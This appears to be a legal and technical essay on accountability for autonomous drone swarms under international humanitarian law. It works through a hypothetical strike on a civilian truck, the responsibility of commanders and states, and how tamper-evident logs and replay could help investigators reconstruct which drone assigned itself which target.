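States and experts disagree in the same way. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States considers that one firing may be only part of an attack and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack. Some workshop participants replied that "every shot is an attack". On that view, there were ten attacks in the valley because all ten drones struck. If three had returned without striking, there would have been seven.

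The Case Matrix Network, which collects legal material on international crimes, quotes two descriptions that favour a broader view. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty calls an attack a specific military operation limited in time and place. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it a course of conduct involving acts of violence. A one-hour mission in one valley fits both fairly well. If a month-long permission to strike launchers anywhere in a province also counted as one attack, the limits of time and place in the first description would mean very little.

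The number of attacks matters because each one requires its own legal assessment and precautions. It also affects proportionality. Suppose one of the launchers stands beside a farmhouse with five people inside. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander weighs five deaths against the advantage of destroying ten launchers. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs those deaths against the advantage of destroying one launcher, and they may well be excessive.

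A broad definition of "attack" also makes it easier to identify who decided on it. Under that definition, the commander decided on the attack at 06:00, without knowing about the truck, which arrived twenty minutes later. Under a narrow definition, the strike on the truck was a separate attack, and no person decided on it at the time because nobody had been in contact with the drones for ten minutes.

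Under the narrow definition, the commander may have decided on all ten strikes in advance. That is believable if the authorization listed ten known launchers, but not if it covered anything in the valley that looked like one. Otherwise, nobody carried out the duties that Article 57 gives to people, and the strike was unlawful even if the drone worked as designed. This would in effect prohibit swarms from choosing targets while out of contact, which would conflict with the American and British view that people can make these judgments well in advance.

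### Who planned or decided?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I doesn't require one person to make the decision to attack. States broadly agree that several people can share the duty to take precautions, as they do in ordinary military planning. That leaves open which of the people behind a swarm of ten drones have this duty.

The commander is the clearest candidate. Courts and lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle called the Rendulic rule after a German general tried after the Second World War. The commander in the valley couldn't have known about that particular truck, but did know that the reconnaissance was an hour old, that civilian traffic might start in the morning and that the drones would continue without a link. Losing contact is also foreseeable when a swarm is built to operate through jamming.

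The experts in the workshop that Bruun and colleagues held listed six things the user of an autonomous weapon should know.

1. The kinds of people or objects it could attack.
2. What determines whether and when it attacks.
3. How the surroundings could affect it.
4. How and when the user can intervene.
5. The facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful.
6. The risks of malfunction and misidentification.

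A swarm makes it harder to know whether drone 7 will attack, since that depends partly on the other drones' bids. It also makes it harder to know whether anyone can intervene, since that depends on the radio link. The experts generally didn't expect a commander to understand the programming in depth, but the commander in the valley would at least have to know that a drone can take over a target after the link fails.

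How far ahead a commander can judge whether a target will be lawful to attack depends on the type of target. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so its status is unlikely to change within the hour. A delivery van is a military target only while someone uses it for military purposes, and a commander at 06:00 can't know whether it will still be in military use at 06:25. The launcher's stable status doesn't help if the software mistakes a truck for a launcher.

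The operator's legal position depends on what he or she could see and do. If the operator had seen the truck on video before the link failed and had a working way to stop the drones, the duty to suspend the attack would have applied. After the link failed, the operator could not affect this strike. An operator who only watched the screen and chose neither the area nor the targets probably didn't plan or decide the attack, although the commander may have made that monitoring one of the precautions.

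The people who set the target values are easier to overlook. Suppose a staff officer gave each launcher 10 points for this mission and subtracted one point per kilometre of flight. Setting these numbers looks like planning, because they determine which launchers the drones attack first. Another duty the ICRC lists under Article 57 applies directly here: attackers who can choose between targets must select the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. The treaty limits this duty to targets that offer a similar military advantage.

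If the score leaves out danger to civilians, as the standard weapon-target assignment formula does, a drone will choose a launcher beside a farmhouse over an equally valuable one in an empty field whenever the first is slightly closer. Article 57 applies to the people who planned the attack, not to the drone, so they are at fault if neither a person nor the formula compared the danger to civilians at each target. If the drones carry different warheads, matching warheads to targets is also a choice of means, and the planners must keep civilian harm low when they leave that choice to an auction.

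Developers are further removed from the decision to attack. Most of the workshop's participants accepted that the duty to take precautions in an attack doesn't, on its face, cover weapon design. An engineer who trained the recognition software two years earlier therefore didn't "decide upon" the attack in the valley. Some participants argued that states must still design weapons so that users can cancel an attack. Others regarded a missing safeguard as one more characteristic of the weapon for the commander to consider. But an engineer who adjusts the weights for this mission the night before does much the same work as the staff officer and should probably count as a planner.

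### State responsibility

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no single person can be identified as having decided on it. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The commander is an organ of the state, so the commander's conduct is attributable to the state even if it exceeded orders. Attribution doesn't depend on which drone struck the truck or whether the drones decided this by auction.

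Proving a breach is harder. Pacholska describes an imaginary base whose automatic defence system identifies a group approaching in the dark as attackers. They are actually villagers fleeing fighters and carrying machetes for protection. In one version, the commander asks human sentries for confirmation, they wrongly give it, and the commander authorizes fire. If no further precaution was feasible, she thinks it defensible to call this an honest and reasonable mistake that doesn't violate IHL. In the other version, the system fires without separate confirmation. She considers this a breach for which the state is responsible, because the commander chose to use a weapon that skipped a feasible check.

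The strike on the truck resembles the second version, but nobody could confirm the target at 06:25 because there was no link. The legal question is therefore what the commander could feasibly have arranged at 06:00. The commander could have set the drones to hold their fire after losing contact, or limited the authorization to fifteen minutes. Feasibility also depends on the military advantage, the danger to the attacker's own forces and whether other weapons would do. A rule against attacking without a link was probably feasible if the launchers were in storage, but might not have been if they were about to fire on a town.

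Lawyers also disagree about whether a mistaken attack on civilians breaches the principle of distinction. Some hold that it does, however careful the attacker was, but Pacholska finds modest support for the view that a breach requires some level of intent. In 2005, a commission judging claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. If intent is necessary, a state may bear no legal responsibility for the driver's death when its forces took every feasible precaution. The same would be true if a human gunner had made the mistake.

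### Individual criminal responsibility

A war crime requires a mental element, so a mistake alone is not enough. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) write in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people could be criminally responsible if they develop or use autonomous weapons intending to attack protected people or objects, or knowing that the weapon will cause excessive civilian harm. The commander in the valley meant to destroy launchers and had seen no civilian traffic, so a prosecution would probably fail.

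Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, falls between intent and innocent error. Bo and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. They also point out that the war crime of indiscriminate attacks has no international definition, and that failing to take precautions isn't a crime in itself. A commander can therefore breach Article 57 through carelessness, and make the state responsible, without committing a war crime.

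How broadly lawyers define the attack may affect the mental element too. Suppose the commander expected 30 civilian trucks to cross the valley and knew that the drones had a 3 percent chance of mistaking any one of them for a launcher. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

**1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60 percent**

The commander could say that a wrong strike on any particular truck was very unlikely, even though the mission as a whole was more likely than not to include a mistake. A broad definition of "attack" makes civilian deaths easier to justify in the farmhouse example, but here it makes the risk the commander knowingly took look larger.

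Dividing the work among people can hinder prosecution more than dividing it among drones. Suppose an engineer knows that the software confuses pipes with launch tubes, and an intelligence officer knows that a drainage crew is working nearby. If neither tells the commander, nobody knows enough to foresee the strike on the crew. A court can't combine what the three people knew to prove that one of them had a guilty mind. This could also happen with artillery, but a swarm probably involves more people who each know only part of how it will behave.

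### Command responsibility

Military commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes they didn't order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, they are responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing or about to commit war crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so the doctrine may seem well suited to prosecuting commanders of autonomous swarms.

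Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If ten pilots had flown over the valley and one had knowingly bombed the truck, that pilot would have committed a crime, and the commander might be responsible for failing to prevent it. Drone 7 can't commit a crime, so command responsibility doesn't cover its error. The doctrine would still apply to the people involved. If the operator had deliberately extended the attack area to include a village, for instance, the commander could be responsible for ignoring clear signs of it.

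Each of the ten pilots could also have refused an unlawful order or broken off the attack on seeing the driver. Replacing the pilots with drones removes those chances to stop the strike, however the drones divide the targets.

### Is there an accountability gap?

An accountability gap would exist if a swarm caused unlawful harm and no one could be held responsible. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It* (2026) that the way designers organize swarms is opening such a gap, though the law hasn't changed. He describes three ways to combine the drones' separate readings into one action.

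Oktenli describes three arrangements. In the first, the group attacks only if every drone's own threshold is met. He says small Ukrainian drone teams worked roughly like this early in the war, and explicit human confirmations made responsibility fairly easy to trace. In the second, a large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and responsibility spreads across the whole group. In the third, one drone leads and the others follow, which makes the decision easier to locate, but every follower inherits the leader's errors. Oktenli writes that a commander "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required".

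His best-known example, Operation Spider's Web, doesn't involve a shared machine decision. Ukraine sent about 100 drones against Russian airbases in June 2025, reportedly with one pilot for each. He also overstates the difficulty of the second pattern when he writes that no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation respected the law. That may be true of the operation as a whole, but lawyers can examine the strike on the truck without knowing how the other nine drones performed.

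He is more convincing about timing. If nobody reviewed the auction's rules before the flight, nobody can add a human judgment to them afterwards. States must already carry out a legal review of new weapons, and he wants that review to establish where human judgment enters each mode of operation. He thinks this requires applying existing law earlier, not rewriting it. The ICRC (2026), by contrast, wants new binding rules, and lists swarm technology among the developments that risk eroding the limits IHL already sets.

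Bo and colleagues are more cautious than either side of the debate over a responsibility gap. They accept that the law of state and individual responsibility applies to autonomous weapons, but identify four obstacles to using it. States disagree about what international humanitarian law requires, the weapons can be unpredictable, many people contribute to their development and use, and opaque software can hinder investigators, although digital logs might help them. Only the unpredictability and the opaque software depend much on the technology, and more drones could make both problems worse.

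Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misidentify who decides on an attack. On his reading, an attack under Article 49 requires an act, and a machine can't act in the legal sense. It carries out a process that a person started, as a guided missile does when it follows its program. Any breach must therefore trace back to the people who deployed the machine. If this is right, using ten drones instead of one does not add any legal deciders.

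Wood also argues that critics confuse the weapon with its use. In his example, a military command centre contains five to ten civilians, and he assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside, while an autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians it mistook for soldiers, perhaps because a cleaner's broom looked like a rifle. He concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too, and that the attacker must choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

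One objection is that the drone singles out the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect of destroying the building. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre. This reply works for a building that a person has identified as a military target, but the valley isn't one, and the drones had permission to attack any launcher they found there. Bruun and colleagues report that some lawyers accept a class of targets as the "specific military objective" that IHL requires, while others insist on one particular target. Wood's argument is therefore much stronger for a swarm with an approved list of targets than for one with an area and a target description.

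His theory does avoid the odd result that an attack might have no attacker, but it puts a heavy burden on the commander, who must meet all the duties of planning and deciding before releasing the drones. Pacholska worries that this could be unfair if a weapon passed its legal review, performed well in tests and still malfunctioned in conditions like those of the tests. She suggests that the law could one day be changed so that states answer directly for fully autonomous weapons as their agents, without anyone first having to find a commander at fault.

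### Does bidding add a legal problem?

Most of the legal difficulty comes from letting a machine select targets while out of contact, whether or not drones divide the targets by auction. The same problems arise if a single drone carrying ten missiles replaces the ten drones. It has the same permission, loses contact at 06:15 and mistakes the truck for a launcher. The commander still doesn't know the exact targets, the operator still can't intervene, and a prosecutor still has to prove intent or knowledge. There is also still a dispute over whether this is one attack or ten, because the drone fires ten times.

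If a person had approved all ten targets individually, the auction would matter even less, because it would only settle which drone struck which launcher.

Bidding adds a problem when it makes the result harder to foresee. A commander may have seen each type of drone identify trucks correctly in tests, but never seen drones take over targets from each other over a poor link. In that case, knowing how each drone performs alone isn't enough to judge the risk of releasing ten of them together.

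A drone may also attack without information that another drone holds. Suppose drone 3 gets a better view of the truck at 06:24 and reclassifies it as civilian, but its message to drone 7 is lost and drone 7 fires. If a single drone had done both jobs, the new image would have led it to cancel the attack. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel when it "becomes apparent" that a target isn't military, but here it hasn't become apparent to any person, and the article places no duty on drone 3.

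The people who planned the mission could have foreseen that messages would get lost. A feasible precaution might have been to make any drone that takes over a target examine it again and hold its fire if it can't confirm the classification. This wouldn't have saved the driver if drone 7 had repeated the earlier mistake. But leaving out such a check would be a human failure in planning the attack, and a court could assess it without determining which drone made the decision.

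## Can investigators reconstruct who assigned what after the event?

In the valley example, drone 7 destroyed a civilian truck that drone 3 had mistaken for a rocket launcher. If anyone alleges that such a strike was a war crime, the state has to investigate. Bo and colleagues note that failing to investigate breaches international law, but that the law doesn't specify what methods to use or what evidence to collect. An inquiry into a swarm therefore depends largely on what the drones recorded and whether those records survived.

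### What the drones should record

The table lists what investigators would need, and what each item could tell them about the strike on the truck.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The drone's own picture of the situation: its position, the objects it detected, their classification and its confidence | Which drones took the truck for a launcher, and when |
| Bids sent and received | Whether drone 7 won because it was closer |
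| Changes to the winner table, and the message behind each change | When drone 7 took over the task, and from which drone |
| Versions of the software and target values | Whether all ten drones scored targets in the same way |
| Authorizations, with their limits and expiry times | Whether the strike was inside the permitted area and period |
| State of the radio links | When the operator lost the ability to intervene |
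| Images and other sensor data at the moment of attack | Whether drone 7 examined the truck again, and what it could see |

A record of the software version is only as reliable as the software that writes it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which each drone compares its software with a known good version and shares the result with the swarm. A protected part of each drone's processor authenticates those messages.

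Records of human approvals need more detail than a yes or no. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log for AI software agents that records who approved an action, when, and what request the approver saw. For a swarm, this would include the image on the operator's screen. The log also records which agent passed on a task and how much authority came with it, and drones could record the same details when they reassign targets.

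### Why the logs don't form one sequence

Investigators could try to merge the ten logs by sorting the entries by time, but the drones' clocks drift apart. A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second is 24 milliseconds fast after a 20-minute mission. In a burst as dense as the one in the ACBBA test described earlier, about 230 messages fit into 24 milliseconds, so sorting by time could put many of them in the wrong order.

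*Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, shows how to order events without accurate clocks. Lamport defines one event as coming before another only if the first could have affected the second. Either both happened on the same machine, in that order, or a chain of messages could have carried news of the first to the second. If neither event could have affected the other, they have no order. Lamport compares this to special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first.

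A vector clock records this kind of order. Each drone keeps a list of counters, one for every drone in the swarm, and follows three rules.

1. It adds one to its own counter whenever it records an event.
2. It attaches the whole list to every message it sends.
3. When it receives a message, it keeps the higher value for each counter, then adds one to its own.

Event X came before event Y if none of X's counters is higher than the matching counter for Y and at least one is lower. Suppose drones A and B bid on the same survey site at about the same time, and C hears both bids. This example counts making and sending a bid as one event to keep the numbers small.

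| Event | Time on that drone's own clock | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A bids 10 on the site | 10:00:05 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B bids 9 on the site | 10:00:03 | (0, 1, 0) |
| C receives A's bid | 10:00:06 | (1, 0, 1) |
| C receives B's bid | 10:00:08 | (1, 1, 2) |
| C bids on another site | 10:00:09 | (1, 1, 3) |

B bid first according to the clock times, but A bid first if its clock is four seconds fast. The vector clocks don't show which bid came first, because A's bid has the higher first counter and B's has the higher second one. They show that neither drone had any information about the other's bid when it made its own, and that C had received both bids before it bid elsewhere.

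Lamport's method uses a single counter per machine and breaks ties with a fixed rule. This puts all events in one sequence, so every machine can process them in the same order. But an investigator could misread the sequence, because it would list A's bid before B's, or the reverse, even though neither affected the other.

Investigators also need to work out what drone 7 in the valley could have known when it fired. Suppose drone 3 reclassified the truck as civilian in its 41st recorded event, and drone 7's log entry for the shot includes drone 3's counter. If that counter is 40 or lower, no news of the change had reached drone 7. If it is 41 or higher, drone 7 had received something sent after the change, and investigators would still need to check whether it included the new classification. Drone 3's log alone isn't enough, because it shows only that the message was sent.

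### When the drone doesn't come back

A drone that attacks by exploding destroys its own log, including the last images of its target. Airliners carry their recorders in rugged units, but such a unit would add weight to a small drone and might not survive a warhead exploding beside it. The other drones' logs can fill only part of the gap. In the main test by Liu and Zhang, at least three quarters of the broadcasts reached nobody, so only the senders could have recorded them.

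Drones can protect their records by copying summaries to each neighbour they meet and uploading them whenever they reach the command post. If three drones hold copies of a log and each has a 50 percent chance of being lost, all three copies are lost 12.5 percent of the time, provided the losses are independent. They aren't independent if all three drones are meant to explode, so it's better to leave copies with reconnaissance drones that are meant to return.

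Copying records to other drones works worst for the last few minutes before a strike. A drone that makes three brief contacts at random times in a 20-minute mission has about a 14 percent chance of making contact in the minute before it strikes, so the copies would usually lack the final sensor data and any late change of assignment. A commander could forbid a strike until another drone has received the attacker's latest record, but then a broken link would also stop the attack.

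*Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes spreading audit records across the swarm. The drones would store cryptographic proofs that each critical action complied with a rule, without revealing the underlying data. Such a proof could show that a drone followed its rules, but investigators who doubted the rules would still need the data.

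### Detecting changes to a log

Someone who wants to hide a mistake could edit the log afterwards. A common defence uses a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data, which changes if anyone alters the data. In a hash chain, each new hash also covers the one before it:

**hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, record k)**

H is the function that computes the hash. Changing record 40 changes h₄₀ and every later hash. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) uses such a chain so that a compromised drone can't quietly erase evidence that the swarm's safety checks rejected its data.

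A person who controls the whole log can still alter record 40 and recompute the rest of the chain, so other machines need to hold some of the hashes. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system built for computer networks, each machine signs its latest hash and gives it to the machines it communicates with. If it later produces a log that doesn't match, they can prove that it changed something. They can also compare the hashes they received to catch a machine that keeps different logs for different audiences. If a swarm splits into groups, the groups can't compare hashes with each other until they reconnect.

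In tests on simulated records, the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without a false alarm. But they point out that nothing can guarantee the truth of entries written after someone has taken over the machine. The system also can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder. On a drone, anything recorded after its last contact could also be altered without detection, because no other machine has a hash that covers it.

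### Coordination is cheap to store and video is not

Liu and Zhang's results give an idea of how much space the negotiations take up. With ten drones and 30 tasks, CC-OPI made about 55 broadcasts for each completed task, each of at most 568 bytes. The drones completed at most 24 tasks on average, so their broadcasts added up to no more than about

**24 × 55 × 568 bytes ≈ 0.75 megabytes**

That total covers the whole swarm for the whole mission. The measured average of 24.4 kilobytes sent per completed task gives a slightly lower total, about 0.6 megabytes. A signed hash on every broadcast, at 156 bytes each as in PeerReview, would add another 0.2 megabytes.

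Ten cameras recording video at 5 megabits per second for 20 minutes would produce 7.5 gigabytes, about 10,000 times as much as the broadcasts. Keeping only the 30 seconds before a strike cuts this to 19 megabytes per attack, which easily fits on a memory card. At 1 megabit per second, however, a 12-second radio contact like those in Liu and Zhang's test is long enough to copy the entire swarm's broadcasts but only 8 percent of one clip.

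A drone could instead send one or two compressed images and a 32-byte hash of the clip. If the clip survives, the hash can show that nobody has altered it. If the clip is lost, the images may be the only evidence of what the drone saw.

### Existing rules and proposals

Flight data recorders and car recorders overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a large aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A drone that flew on after a strike could erase the evidence in the same way, so its recorder should lock the relevant entries when the drone attacks.

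*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a similar recorder in robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The standard requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, and the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, in case they differ. Camera images and the robot's decisions, with the reasons for them, are optional, but would have to be compulsory for an armed drone. The draft also has no dedicated field for messages between robots, although manufacturers can add their own fields.

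Military commitments are more general. Bo and colleagues report that the United States has made AI traceability a priority and that the United Kingdom wants "an auditable trail of the decision makers". Portugal holds that investigators must always be able to trace the use of force to the person operating the machine. When a swarm has lost contact, nobody is operating the machine at the moment of attack, so investigators have to trace the attack to the authorization and the people who set its limits. The record-keeping rule in the US Senate committee's draft defence bill is more specific. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* of January 2026, some participants at the UN talks noted that a draft text had dropped previously agreed language on traceability.

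Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that prevented states from tracing conduct would probably be incompatible with IHL, and that states shouldn't deploy it. An ordinary bomb keeps no log, but investigators can still trace its use because people choose the target before releasing it, and the records of that choice are kept elsewhere. If a drone chooses its own target, the only record of the choice may be on board when it explodes.

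Good logs also don't guarantee an independent inquiry, because outside investigators usually depend on the state to hand the logs over. Armies have reasons to refuse, since a complete log would reveal tactics and sensor performance. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry separately, so an operator can unlock three entries out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest secret. This could make armies more willing to cooperate, but they could still withhold the entries investigators need.

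Investigators have little practical experience to draw on. *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (2026) finds that drone forensics research has concentrated on extracting flight logs and other data, often in controlled settings rather than real investigations. Reconstructing an auction when several logs are damaged or missing is harder than extracting data.

### A replay shows what happened, not whether it was reasonable

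If the logs survive, investigators can replay the auction. Machines in PeerReview routinely use replay to check one another. They start a reference copy of another machine's software from a saved state, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with those in the log. A mismatch means that the machine didn't follow its program. Replay requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. CBBA can meet that condition because a fixed rule breaks ties. Distributed genetic search makes random choices, so the drones would also have to record the random numbers they used.

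Investigators can also change an input in the replay. They could deliver the lost message from drone 3 to see whether drone 7 would have held its fire, or lower a launcher's value to see which drone would have been assigned to it. This test is most reliable for a single decision. If drone 7 had turned away, its later decisions would have depended on images that its camera never recorded, and a replay can't supply them.

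A replay also doesn't check whether the recorded inputs were accurate. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, an error that can't be detected from its log alone. Similarly, drone 7's log may show a correctly run auction for a target recorded as a launcher, when the target was actually a truck carrying pipes.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would show investigators exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for software like Arkin's ethical governor, which checks written rules one by one, but much less so for the image recognition that mistook the truck for a launcher. As Bo and colleagues explain, investigators can see a machine-learning system's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other.

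Even a full explanation of the software wouldn't show whether people had given it reasonable instructions. Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between following a protocol's rules and serving its purpose. If a shared storage system lets members contribute nothing, a member who contributes nothing breaks no rule, and checking the logs won't flag it. Drone 7 may likewise have applied its scoring formula correctly. The logs would show that a launcher was worth 10 points and that danger to civilians didn't count, but not why the planners chose that formula or whether anyone had warned them about it.

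Investigators have to ask people why a target was given its value. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and considered their accounts alongside the robot's log. After the strike in the valley, the witnesses would include the commander, the staff officer who set the values and any lawyer who reviewed them. Their memories may be poor months later, so the planning software could require anyone who sets a target value to enter their name and a reason at the time. An entry of a few sentences would take up less space than one of CC-OPI's broadcasts.
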